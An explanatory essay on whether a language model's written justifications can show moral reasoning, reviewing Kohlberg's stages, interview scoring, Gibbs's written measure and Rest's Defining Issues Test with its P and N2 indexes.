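# Can a Language Model's Explanations Show That It Reasons Morally?

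## What an explanation would have to show

Moral reasoning is the thinking that leads a person to a judgment about what someone ought to do. Psychologists study it by telling people short stories that contain a moral conflict, asking what the character should do, and then asking why. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used this method with children in the early 1930s. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg took it up to chart how moral thinking develops from childhood to adulthood. Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and score the models' explanations. What they can conclude from the scores depends on what they think an explanation is evidence of.

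Kohlberg's best-known story is about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He paid $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Should he have done that?

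*Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985), a textbook chapter, collects people's answers to this question. Some said that Heinz should steal the drug for his wife "because she might return the favor some day". One young man said that a husband has a duty to save his wife, that the danger to her life "transcends every other standard you might use to judge his action", and that Heinz should do as much for a stranger. These respondents gave the same verdict (the answer to the moral question), but their justifications (the reasons people state in support of a verdict) have very little in common. A psychologist who counted only verdicts would miss this difference. Verdicts are also a poor guide to conduct. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) cites a survey in which 75 percent of American adults called the theft wrong, though most said they might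 do it themselves.

### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg therefore scored the reasons. He followed 75 American boys from early adolescence into adulthood, questioned them every three years, and sorted their reasoning into six stages on three levels. The table condenses the definitions in *The Child as a Moral Philosopher* (Kohlberg, 1968), which was written for general readers, and adds a reason about Heinz for each stage, adapted from Crain.

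| Level | Stage | What makes an action right | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment and deferring to power | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's own needs, with favors exchanged as in a market | His wife might return the favor |
| Conventional | 3 | Pleasing or helping others and having good intentions | He was a good man for wanting to save her |
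| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and maintaining the social order | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos |
| Postconventional | 5 | Respecting general rights, and standards that a whole society has examined and agreed on | Laws bind us, but her right to live comes before property |
| Postconventional | 6 | Following universal principles of justice that one has chosen in conscience | Even the druggist would put life first if he might find himself in the wife's place |

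Postconventional reasoning, the highest level, appeals to principles that people can use to judge laws and customs. It comprises Stages 5 and 6. Crain reports that Kohlberg stopped scoring answers at Stage 6, at least for a time, because few people consistently reasoned at that stage and his dilemmas did not distinguish it from Stage 5.

The scheme depends on distinguishing the structure of someone's reasoning, which is its form, from its content, which is the side they take or the values they name. Kohlberg illustrated this with a version of the story in which a starving woman needs food. Many boys in a Taiwanese village said the husband should steal it because "if she dies he'll have to pay for her funeral". Boys in an Atayal village, where funerals cost little, said he should steal it because he needed his wife to cook for him. The content differs with local custom, but the structure is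 the same Stage 2 calculation of what the wife is worth to her husband.

People whose reasoning has the same structure can also reach opposite verdicts. Most children at Stage 1 condemn the theft, but Crain describes one who approves of it because Heinz asked first, did not take anything big, and won't get punished. People at different stages can also use the same words. People at Stage 4 often speak of a "right to life", but they base that right on the authority of their group or religion, whereas people at Stage 5 try to work out what any society ought to value. A scorer who went by vocabulary would confuse the two stages, which is one reason Kohlberg's interviewers asked follow-up questions.

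Kohlberg held that people pass through his stages in a fixed order and skip none, so he could take a Stage 5 answer as evidence of years of development in the person who gave it. A language model can produce a Stage 5 answer without ever having reasoned at Stage 4, so a researcher who scores that answer needs some other reason to think the stage describes anything beyond the text.

### How a language model comes to write a justification

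A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. For most models, that collection almost certainly includes textbooks and web pages about Heinz, many of which list the six stages with sample answers.

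After this training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training. In a common form, people or other AI models rate candidate answers, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Someone who rates an answer about Heinz sees only the text. They can reward a justification for being clear, fair or considerate, but they cannot check whether it correctly describes the computation that produced the verdict.

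Many current models write a chain of thought, which is text produced while working towards an answer. Because each new token depends on all the text before it, a chain of thought can affect the verdict that follows. But it may have no effect if the model already heavily favors one verdict before writing the first word. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a chain of thought is a generated sequence of tokens and not necessarily a faithful account of the computation behind the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a model's stated reasons match what caused its answer.

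An explanation that the user requests afterwards has a weaker link to the verdict. The model is then generating text that plausibly follows a question, an answer and the word "why". It processes the whole conversation as it writes, so some traces of the earlier computation remain available, but nothing ensures that the explanation describes them. If a user changed the verdict in the conversation to its opposite and asked "why" again, the model might well write a fluent defense of a verdict it never gave.

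### Three claims

Someone who reads a good moral explanation from a model might draw any of three conclusions from it:

1. The model can produce good moral reasons.
2. Those reasons brought about its verdict.
3. Its verdicts follow morally relevant considerations when cases change.

The explanation is direct evidence for claim 1 because a reader can judge the reasons it gives. Models have done well by this measure for some time. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that people rated a model's moral evaluations higher in quality than those written by other people, and that the model's advantage was larger for harm to a person than for breaches of convention. Non-specialists wrote the human passages, and the experimenters suggested a harder comparison with philosophy students or faculty.

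Claim 1 can hold without claim 2. Suppose a model's training data included the Heinz story thousands of times, usually with approval of the theft, and this association alone produces the verdict "steal". When asked why, the model gives good reasons why life matters more than property, but those reasons played no part in its verdict. Such a model may well answer "steal" even in a retelling where the drug cures only baldness.

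Most evaluations would not catch this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews how researchers test the moral competence of language models. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the state of machine ethics testing, the review found that only some studies assess justifications at all, and that those typically rely on subjective ratings or surface checks such as consistency, without testing whether the reasoning supports the decision. Even that test would not be enough to establish claim 2, because a reason can support a verdict, as a lawyer's argument supports the client's case, without having led anyone to it.

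Claim 2 can hold without claim 3. A model's chain of thought about Heinz might focus on the dying wife, and those sentences might tip the verdict towards stealing. If someone then rewrote the story in the style of a police report without changing the facts, the chain of thought might focus on the burglary instead and tip the verdict the other way. Both explanations would be accurate about what produced their verdicts, but the style of the prose would have determined which reason the model focused on.

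Claim 3 can also hold when the first two fail. A parent may settle children's quarrels fairly for years but, when asked how, say only that "fair is fair". Similarly, a model's verdicts could respond to the right features of each case while its written explanations cited principles that had no influence on those verdicts. Conversely, the child who worries about punishment may be reporting the real cause of his verdict, which would make claim 2 true of him even though his reason is a poor one.

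In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) turn claim 3 into something researchers can test without reading any explanation. A system's verdicts should respond to changes in the morally relevant features of a situation and stay the same when those features do. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, including monitoring a chemical plant with a developing leak, and varied both the wording and the stakes. The leak, for instance, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. With the stakes held fixed, rewording changed the rate at which a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. That was the largest shift and not a typical one, but no model behaved coherently across all three jobs.

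Passing Libert and colleagues' test would not fully establish claim 3. They deliberately avoid saying which option is right in an ordinary dilemma, and a model that always waited for human approval could score well on stability however bad the leak became. They call their conditions a floor for this reason. Going further requires deciding which features of a case matter morally and how much, and people disagree about that.

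### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and several universities, drew a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service that interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Freire and colleagues trace the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know of their language from how they use it on a given occasion. Competence commonly serves to explain performance in people, but Freire and colleagues argue that a good answer from a model does not justify inferring an underlying understanding.

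That inference faces what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model reasons about a moral problem or reproduces the look of such reasoning. Later writers interpret the problem in two ways. Freire and colleagues stress the reproduction of patterns from training data, which suggests testing the model on a case that cannot have been in that data. Libert and colleagues stress the absence of stable commitments behind a model's answers, which calls for testing many variants of one case. May asks for both kinds of test, with new questions designed to keep a model from succeeding by guessing what the listener hopes to hear, and sets of relevant and irrelevant details that testers can swap in and out. For example, whether a lie to a spouse protects a surprise party affects how wrong the lie is, but whether the day is Monday or Tuesday does not.

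Familiar dilemmas such as Heinz are weak on both counts, and their writers have also already picked out what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested models on standard vignettes and then on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from MINT Lab, the research group to which some of the paper's authors belong, reports that the models generally beat non-expert humans on the first set, while several did significantly worse than humans on the second. The models were those of early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current systems.

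The meaning of "moral competence" varies across this literature. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, a definition that a person who keeps promises purely from fear would meet. Freire and colleagues note a much stronger sense, reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and hold that current models lack it. The definition from Haas and colleagues falls between these. It is closest to claim 3, but also requires that the relevant considerations produce the verdict. It does not require the model to state those considerations correctly, so a model could be competent in this sense and still explain itself badly. Inferring competence from an explanation therefore requires claim 2 as well.

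A fair objection is that people rarely have to meet claim 2. An appeal court asks whether a judge's written reasons support the ruling, not whether she had made up her mind before writing them. Kohlberg's scorers classified the reasons a boy gave without proving that those reasons had led to his judgment. Psychologists have since gathered much evidence that people misreport the reasons for their judgments. If human explanations are useful anyway, rejecting a model's explanation because we don't know what caused it looks like a double standard.

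The objection succeeds for some purposes. A person who asks a model for advice about a dilemma can weigh the reasons it offers and accept or reject them on their merits, which requires only claim 1. The objection is less convincing when someone hands the decision over, as in May's example of an AI system that allocates organ transplants. There the explanation has to indicate how the system will decide cases that nobody will check. A person's stated reason partly indicates how she will decide later cases because it commits her. Others will remember it, hold her to it next time and think less of her if she drops it, and she often has to live with the consequences of the decision herself. A model's explanation carries no such commitment by default, and the swings that Libert and colleagues measured under mere rewording are a reason not to assume one.

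## Scoring the reasons people give in interviews

Kohlberg scored moral reasons with the Moral Judgment Interview, a production task, which means that respondents state reasons in their own words. A trained interviewer asks about dilemmas like Heinz's, and a scorer then compares the transcript with sample reasons in a manual to assign a stage. Anne Colby and Kohlberg published the final manual as part of *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987). The interview has three equivalent forms, so researchers can retest someone with different dilemmas.

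### From transcript to stage

Interviewers ask what Heinz should do and avoid asking what the respondent would do. Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, explain that the aim is to learn the respondent's standards, not to predict their behavior. Interviewers then change details of the story or ask about broader issues. Should Heinz steal the drug if he doesn't love his wife? Should he steal it for a stranger? Why should people obey the law in general?

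Many answers would be impossible to score without the follow-up questions. Suppose a respondent says that Heinz should steal the drug "because she's his wife". The respondent may mean that Heinz needs her to run the household (Stage 2), that a good husband would do it (Stage 3), or that marriage vows create a duty (Stage 4). The interviewer asks why it matters that she is his wife, and the reply usually shows which was meant. A fear of jail can also fit more than one stage. A child who thinks stealing is wrong because people get punished for it is at Stage 1, but Elm and Weber place an adult's worry about going to jail at Stage 2, where jail is one drawback among others.

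Scoring takes 17 steps. In steps 1 to 6, the scorer divides the transcript into "interview judgments", each roughly one reason for or against an action. In steps 7 to 14, she matches these to "criterion judgments", the manual's standardized examples of reasoning at each stage. In steps 15 to 17, she combines the matches into a score.

The scorer classifies the content of a reason in three ways before considering its stage. The issue is the side of the dilemma that the reason supports. In the Heinz dilemma, this is either life or law, while other dilemmas set conscience against punishment, or a contract against authority. The norm is the value that the respondent appeals to, such as property or affection. The element is the respondent's ground for caring about that norm, such as its consequences for a group. The scorer then looks for a criterion judgment with the same content and checks whether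 the reasoning has the same structure.

This invented answer illustrates stages based on their general definitions, not the manual's exact wording: "He should take it. A husband who stood by while his wife died wouldn't be much of a husband. I can see why it has to be illegal, though. If everybody with a good reason broke in somewhere, the law would stop protecting anyone."

| The respondent's reason | Issue | Norm | Element | Stage |
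|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husband who stood by wouldn't be much of a husband | Life | Affection | Good character | 3 |
| If everybody with a good reason broke in, the law would stop protecting anyone | Law | Law | Consequences for the group | 4 |

"He should take it" receives no stage because it is only a verdict. The respondent's higher-scoring reason still counts, even though it supports the side he rejected.

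A full interview covers several dilemmas and yields many more judgments. In a 1984 review, reprinted in *An Ethic of Care* (Larrabee, 1993), the psychologist Lawrence Walker described how scorers combine them. Suppose nine of twelve judgments match Stage 3 and three match Stage 4. The scorer assigns the most frequent stage and adds the next most frequent if it accounts for at least 25 percent of the judgments, so the respondent is at Stage 3 with a minor Stage 4. The scorer can also calculate a "moral maturity score" on a scale from 100 to 500 by multiplying each stage number by its percentage of the judgments and adding the results, which here gives 75 × 3 + 25 × 4 = 325.

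None of the 17 steps tests whether a reason led to the verdict, so the score reflects only which reasons a person or language model can give when questioned.

### Can both sides reach every stage?

Classifying content first should stop scorers from rewarding the verdict they prefer, so that someone who condemns the theft can score as high as someone who approves of it. This seems achievable at the lower stages, where Kohlberg's respondents argued both for and against stealing. It also seems achievable at Stage 4, where one person can defend the theft by citing Heinz's duty to his wife and another can condemn it by citing the need for public order.

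Kunka (1985), in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*, doubted that anyone could make a plausible case at the top of the scale, the postconventional level, for putting the druggist's property above the wife's life. A defender might argue that property rights, which protect everyone, would protect nobody if each person could suspend them when his own need was great enough. But this closely resembles the Stage 4 warning about disorder, and a scorer might well classify it as Stage 4. A respondent who had thought hard and still opposed the theft could then not reach as high a score as one who supported it.

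Some research suggests that people at certain stages favor certain solutions. Kohlberg's defenders replied that there is no steady movement towards one side across all six stages. Kunka thought this reply did not answer the sharpest critics, the psychologists Robert Hogan and Nicholas Emler. Hogan and Emler largely accepted the early stages and disputed only the boundary between conventional and postconventional reasoning in adults, which they believed separated conservatives from liberals. Several studies had found that Stage 4 reasoning was associated with "law and order" conservatism and postconventional reasoning with left-wing views.

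That correlation doesn't show which side is right. People who learn to judge laws by principle might become more liberal as a result, or scorers following the manual might be counting liberal opinions as principles. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare conservatives and liberals who reason equally well by some independent standard. The stage score can't be that standard because its validity is what's in dispute. The manual's separation of structure from content is therefore more convincing for Stages 1 to 4 than for the principled stages, which Kohlberg cared about most.

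### Reliability and the twenty-year follow-up

Trained scorers who use the same manual agree closely. In *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues found correlations between raters of .92 to .98, depending on the form of the interview. When they interviewed people twice, a few weeks apart, the two scores correlated at .96 or higher, and most people's scores moved by no more than a third of a stage. These are excellent figures for a test that relies on open-ended talk. But correlations are higher in samples that mix children with adults, because almost any scorer can tell a ten-year-old's reasoning from a thirty-year-old's. The figures are weaker evidence that scorers can separate two adults who are half a stage apart.

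The same monograph reports twenty years of follow-up on 58 boys from Kohlberg's original sample, who were 10, 13 or 16 at the start. No boy skipped a stage between successive interviews, and scores fell in only about 4 percent of the comparisons. This is the best evidence that a stage score describes something about the person, not only the transcript. If the interview measured little more than the respondent's mood that day, scores would have gone down about as often as up.

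The follow-up is weaker evidence that the rising scores reflected moral structure. Vocabulary and schooling also increase as boys grow up, and would also produce scores that rarely fall. Walker notes that Kohlberg revised his stage definitions and scoring to better account for these longitudinal data, so the revisions may explain part of the orderly sequence.

Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, tested the order of the stages by asking 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of the different stages by moral sophistication. The students' ranking matched the predicted order. This suggests that people can recognize the hierarchy without studying the manual, but it falls far short of showing that they develop through the stages one by one.

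Agreement drops when the manual changes. Walker cites a correlation of .39 between scores from Kohlberg's original manual and the later one, so they share about 15 percent of their variance. Scores from the later editions are closer to each other but still differ. In *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, Rupp (1996) scored interviews with 70 high school students using the 1979 edition and rescored them several years later using the 1987 edition. The scores correlated at .73, yet 48 percent of the students changed level. Some of those changes may reflect a shift in Rupp's scoring habits, but the students' answers were the same both times. Anyone comparing stage scores across studies therefore needs to know which edition the scorers used.

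### Gibbs's shorter written measure

The interview is labor-intensive because it needs a skilled interviewer, a transcript and a scorer who has learned the manual. John Gibbs, who had worked with Colby and Kohlberg on the scoring system, and several colleagues developed a production task that takes less labor, the Sociomoral Reflection Measure–Short Form (SRM-SF). Respondents answer eleven written questions about everyday values. For example, they mark how important it is to keep a promise and then write why. Whole groups can take the test at once. The scoring manual by Gibbs, Basinger and colleagues sorts the values into contract and truth, affiliation, life, property and law, and legal justice.

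Gibbs dropped the dilemmas entirely. This is a simple way to deal with the problem of content, because nearly everyone agrees that promises matter and so argues for the same side. But respondents never have to choose between conflicting values. Someone may explain very well why promises and lives matter, yet have no idea what to do when keeping a promise would lead to someone's death.

The measure also dropped the interviewer, so nobody asks a respondent who writes "because it's important" to say more. Its scoring stops at Stage 4, which avoids the disputed boundary with postconventional reasoning, but a researcher who wants to know whether someone reasons beyond convention needs another method. *SRM-SFO* (Brugman, 2021) describes a later multiple-choice version in which respondents still rate a value first and then consider reasons for it.

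### Fluency, tacit knowledge and the interviewer

People earn credit in an interview only for reasons they can put into words. Elm and Weber warn that this may confuse skill at reasoning with skill at talking. *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning* (Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes, 2016) reports that Kohlberg put the correlation between moral stage and intelligence at .30 to .50. His theory predicts some overlap, since he held that each moral stage requires a matching level of general cognitive development. The correlation doesn't show how much of the overlap is due to reasoning ability rather than verbal ability.

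A person can also rely on a distinction she cannot state. A nurse may treat withholding bad news from a patient quite differently from lying about it but struggle to explain the difference, so her interview score would understate what she knows. James Rest, who designed a rival test, objected to interviews partly for this reason and preferred to have people choose among reasons he supplied.

The interviewer can also push the score the other way. A respondent who is asked "why?" for the fifth time may come up with a principle that had played no part in his thinking. The transcript shows the order in which he gave his reasons, but not which of them he already held. Elm and Weber describe a study that compared two similar groups of managers, one interviewed aloud and the other on paper, and found no difference in their stages. This is weak evidence that the interviewer's presence doesn't affect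 the score. But the groups contained different people, and the written version also had follow-up questions, so we can learn little from it about the effect of being pressed for reasons. Walker suspected that written answers could also distort scores. An early questionnaire study had classified many university students as preconventional, and he thought ambiguous written answers might be partly responsible, along with stage definitions that Kohlberg later changed.

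Scores also depend on the dilemma. In *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, Wark gave 110 undergraduates a short form of Kohlberg's test and also asked them about real-life dilemmas. The students reasoned at lower stages about the real dilemmas, and lower still when the dilemma was personal. This may be because people find it easier to reason from principle when they have nothing at stake. A score on the Heinz dilemma may show someone's best reasoning more than their usual reasoning, and it doesn't reliably predict how they will argue when their own job or marriage is involved.

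### Gilligan's objection

Carol Gilligan, who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued that his scheme undervalued one way of thinking about morality. Larrabee describes it as a voice of care and responsibility, in which people see themselves as connected to others and try to prevent harm and maintain relationships. Gilligan found it mainly in women, though she allowed that men could share it. In one of her examples, a boy and a girl, both 11 and judged equally intelligent, discuss the Heinz dilemma. Dunkel and colleagues recount that Gilligan thought both children saw the need for agreement, but the boy looked for it through logic and law and the girl through communication between the people involved. Concern for relationships characterizes Stage 3 in Kohlberg's scheme, so a scorer could easily place the girl lower than the boy.

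There were grounds for suspicion, since Kohlberg had derived his stages from boys and most of his dilemmas are about men. Researchers who changed the sex of the main character got contradictory results. Bussey and Maughan's *Gender differences in moral reasoning* found that men reasoned at a higher stage when the character was male, but other studies found this effect only in women, found the opposite, or found no effect.

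Walker reviewed 108 samples totaling about 8,000 people. Only eight samples clearly favored males, and the few differences among children favored girls. A combined statistical test found no significant male advantage (p = .23). Among adults, four of 21 samples favored men, but the men and women often differed in education and work too. In one of them, nearly all the men had careers in business or the professions, while 6 percent of the women had jobs.

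The psychologist Diana Baumrind replied that only the adult samples were relevant, because the dispute concerns the highest stages, which children rarely reach. She also objected to using education to explain away the differences. If a score depends on schooling and social position, she argued, that is itself a problem for a theory of moral development. Her criticism of the pooling is fair, and it weakens Walker's combined test. But even the adult samples that showed a sex difference did not support the popular claim that women typically stop at Stage 3 while men go on to Stage 4.

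Equal average scores for men and women don't fully answer Gilligan's objection, because the manual could still give too little credit to care. If men and women appealed to care equally often, both would lose the same number of points, and comparing their averages would not reveal the problem. Wark's *Real-Life Moral Judgment* found something close to this equal use of care when 30 men and 30 women listed the main issues in real-life dilemmas. Their lists varied with the dilemma and the person, but the differences between people were unrelated to gender.

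Rescoring gives a more direct test of whether the manual underrates care. Constance Holstein scored the same set of interviews with an older and a newer method. The men's most common stage was 4 with both methods, but the women's rose from 3 to 4. Colby said that the revisions should stop scorers from underrating women for talking about love and relationships. Gilligan therefore seems to have been right about the early manuals, and Kohlberg conceded that his original scoring might have discounted this kind of morality. It is harder to tell whether the 1987 edition scores care fairly at the highest stages, because scorers can match a reason only to examples that Colby and Kohlberg thought to include.

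## Scoring the reasons people recognize

James Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974, is a recognition task, in which respondents rate and rank reasons that someone else has written. It needs no interviewer, transcript or scorer, and about half a million people had taken it by the end of the 1990s. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that Kohlberg compared the project to turning lead into gold, because a measure of moral judgment made from check marks seemed too good to be true. Respondents never have to state a reason, so a high score isn't direct evidence even for claim 1, that someone can produce good moral reasons, though Rest thought it was evidence of something that interviews miss.

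### A dilemma and twelve fragments

Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, introduced a revised version of the test and printed one of its stories. Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving, and a rich man in his village is hoarding food until the price rises. Should Mustaq steal some? Respondents mark how strongly they favor or disfavor the theft. They then rate the importance of 12 short items, each a question that someone might consider when deciding, and rank the four most important. Four of the items show the range:

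| Item | Type |
|---|---|
| "Is Mustaq Singh courageous enough to risk getting caught for stealing?" | Personal interest |
| "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?" | Maintaining norms |
| Do laws stand in the way of a person's "most basic claim"? | Postconventional |
| "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" | Meaningless |

The test doesn't label its items. The first three labels here follow Han, Dawson and colleagues, who label very similar items about Heinz in *Developmental Level of Moral Judgment Influences Behavioral Patterns during Moral Decision-making*.

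Rest and his colleagues came to call the types "schemas", general knowledge structures in long-term memory that people use to interpret new situations. The personal interest schema combines Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3, the maintaining norms schema corresponds to Stage 4, and the postconventional schema corresponds to Stages 5 and 6. Stage 1 has no schema because the test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, and people who read that well have usually moved past Stage 1. The test estimates how much weight a person gives to each type of thinking instead of placing them at a single stage. Development is a gradual shift in those weights.

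Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, explain that each item is a fragment, with just enough of a line of thought to activate a schema, and the respondent has to fill in the rest. Someone who has already wondered what laws are for can see the point of asking about a "basic claim", while someone who hasn't may find the question obscure and pass over it. If the item gave a full argument from basic rights, many people might admire it even though they could never have followed the idea on their own.

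Rest and his colleagues phrased the items as questions so that they would not openly argue for either verdict. This separates structure from content less strictly than Kohlberg's manual does, and Kohlberg complained that the DIT mixed the two up. Some of the questions do favor one verdict. The one about upholding the community's laws counts against the theft, while another asks whether private property exists to let the rich exploit the poor.

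### The P score

For over 20 years, researchers mainly used the P score, the share of ranking points that a respondent gives to postconventional items. Such an item earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Suppose someone takes the original version, which has six dilemmas, with these results:

| Dilemma | Ranks given to postconventional items | Points |
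|---|---|---|
| Heinz and the drug | 1st, 3rd | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Reporting an escaped prisoner | 2nd | 3 |
| Stopping a student newspaper | 1st, 2nd | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| A dying patient who asks for a fatal dose | 4th | 1 |
| Hiring a minority worker despite customers' prejudice | None | 0 |
| Students protesting against a war | 2nd, 4th | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Total | | 21 of 60 |

The P score is 21/60, or 35 percent. It doesn't depend on the respondent's verdicts or ratings. Nobody can score above 95 percent, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional items. The Heinz dilemma has three, according to Han and colleagues, so the maximum score on it is 9 out of 10 points.

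If three of the 12 Heinz items are postconventional, a person who ranks the items at random will earn 2.5 points out of 10 on average, which is a P score of 25. A score in the twenties may therefore be due to chance, and it doesn't show that someone does a quarter of their moral thinking in terms of principles.

### What N2 adds

The P score uses nothing that respondents reveal about the lower-stage items except that they left room for others in the top four. Rest and colleagues proposed a new index, N2, that also uses the ratings:

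N2 = P + 3 × (H − L) / S

H is the respondent's average rating of the Stage 5 and 6 items, and L is their average rating of the Stage 2 and 3 items. Higher ratings mean greater importance. S is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the respondent's ratings of all these items. Rest and colleagues multiply by three to give the two parts similar weight, then rescale the result so that N2 has the same mean and spread as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

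Two people can both have a P score of 35 even though one rates the question of Mustaq's courage as unimportant and the other rates it almost as highly as the question about basic claims. N2 gives the first person a higher score. The idea came partly from the German psychologist Georg Lind, who noticed in the 1970s that the gap between ratings of high-stage and low-stage items widens with education.

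A study of an ethics course for dental students found progress that the P score largely missed. After the course, about half the students gave more weight to postconventional items and less to Stage 4 items. The other half moved from Stages 2 and 3 towards Stage 4. This second group had also learned to reject self-interested or one-sided reasons, but their P scores changed little.

Across four studies of ethics teaching, with 502 participants, N2 showed the change from before to after more clearly (t = 13.94) than P did (t = 11.20). The gain is modest, since the two indexes correlate at about .95, and P was slightly better at predicting attitudes to law and order. Rest and colleagues had also tried dozens of formulas on much the same collection of studies, so N2's advantage may be partly due to chance. In that search, weighting each item by how people had responded to it in a pool of over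 58,000 tests gave worse results than counting all the items of a stage equally.

### Rest's case against interviews

Rest argued that people can report the products of their thinking much better than the operations that led to them. A three-year-old who speaks in grammatical sentences can't state the rules of grammar. In an experiment that Rest and colleagues cite, participants saw irregular polygons too briefly to recognize them later, but they still liked those polygons better than new ones and couldn't say why. If moral judgment works the same way, an interviewee who explains a verdict is offering a theory about their own mind. Psychologists who quote that explanation to support their own theory risk arguing in a circle.

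To show that this risk is real, Rest and colleagues compared different interviewers' results. Kohlberg's interviewees talked like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory of justice Kohlberg had used to define Stage 6. Gilligan's talked like feminists. Interviewees of the psychologists James Youniss and Miranda Yates said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all.

The comparison is a useful warning but weak evidence, because the three research teams questioned different people about different things and each chose which passages to print. The researchers may have mostly quoted people who agreed with them, or the interviewees may have picked up their interviewers' ideas. Only the second possibility would make the explanations themselves unreliable, and it doesn't easily explain Kohlberg's twenty-year follow-up. Boys interviewed at 10 gave very different answers at 30, though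 their interviewers held the same theory throughout.

### Do ratings escape the same objection?

People don't lose points for being inarticulate when they rate reasons, as they can in interviews, but they are still reporting on themselves. Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, write that they "assume" people are clearer about which issues matter to them than about how to justify a course of action. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the evidence about polygons and grammar. If people don't know what produced their verdicts, they may not know which considerations influenced them most either.

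The order of the tasks makes this worse. Respondents choose a verdict before they rate the items, so they can pick items that suit a decision they made for other reasons. Someone who favors the theft out of pity for Mustaq's children may still rank the question about basic claims first because it looks like the best reason available.

The charge of echoing also applies to the DIT, perhaps more strongly. Its respondents can only accept or reject items that Rest and his colleagues wrote with their own theory in mind, whereas interviewees can say something their interviewer didn't expect. A villager who thinks mainly about what neighbors owe each other in hard times would find no DIT item that quite expresses this.

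One study suggests that ratings reflect what people endorse more than what they can understand. Narvaez and Bock describe 1987 research on fundamentalist seminary students, who had the postconventional schema available but chose not to use it, preferring items about maintaining norms because these fitted their religious beliefs. A low P score can therefore come from conviction as well as from a lack of sophistication.

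Response times are more promising because people can't adjust them as easily to make a good impression. Narvaez and Bock report that people rate an item faster when it fits the schema they are already using. Han and colleagues built a simplified version of the test to time each choice, and found that how quickly people made choices based on their preferred schema depended on their level of moral development. These results make it less likely that ratings are arbitrary, but they don't establish claim 2, that the stated reasons brought about the verdict, because people can respond quickly to a familiar consideration that didn't influence their decision.

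*About the DIT*, from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, describes the developers' "utilizer score", which measures how well a respondent's top-ranked items match their verdict on the same story. A poor match would be a reason to doubt that those items guided the verdict. We would expect a good match if the items guided the verdict, but also if the respondent chose them afterwards to fit it.

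### Catching bogus answers

A test that people take in groups, often anonymously, attracts careless answers. Rest and colleagues had seen answer sheets on which the filled-in bubbles formed Christmas trees. They check for four problems and discard the whole test if any of them is serious enough:

- **Random answers.** A respondent's ratings should agree with their rankings. If someone ranks an item as the most important, they shouldn't have rated another item higher. Some inconsistency is normal because people change their minds as they read.
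- **Missing answers.** Respondents who leave out many ratings or rankings probably weren't trying.
- **Choosing by style.** Some items sound lofty but mean nothing, like the one about "the epitome of eating". Anyone who ranks too many of these highly is probably responding to the sound of the words.
- **Failing to discriminate.** Some respondents give nearly every item the same rating.

Elm and Weber note that the instructions tell respondents to expect meaningless items. These items guard against people who want to look sophisticated. They work because the real items are fragments too, so a person who can't complete the thought behind a real item has little basis for telling it apart from nonsense in the same style. Whether someone can raise their score by pretending is a separate question.

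The cutoffs are partly guesswork. For the DIT2, Rest and colleagues made fake answer sheets, some filled in from a table of random numbers and others marked in Christmas tree patterns, and adjusted the limits by trial and error until the checks caught them all. The older, stricter checks had often removed more than a tenth of a sample, and they can remove far more when respondents have little reason to concentrate. When Han and colleagues surveyed 246 students online for course credit, 87 failed the original test's screening.

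### Testing the new version

Rest and colleagues gave both versions of the test to 200 people at four levels of education. They scored the original DIT with P and the older checks, and the DIT2 with N2 and the new checks.

| Group | People tested | Original DIT, mean P | DIT2, mean N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 47 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| New college students | 35 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College seniors | 65 | 33.7 | 40.4 |
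| Graduate and professional students | 53 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

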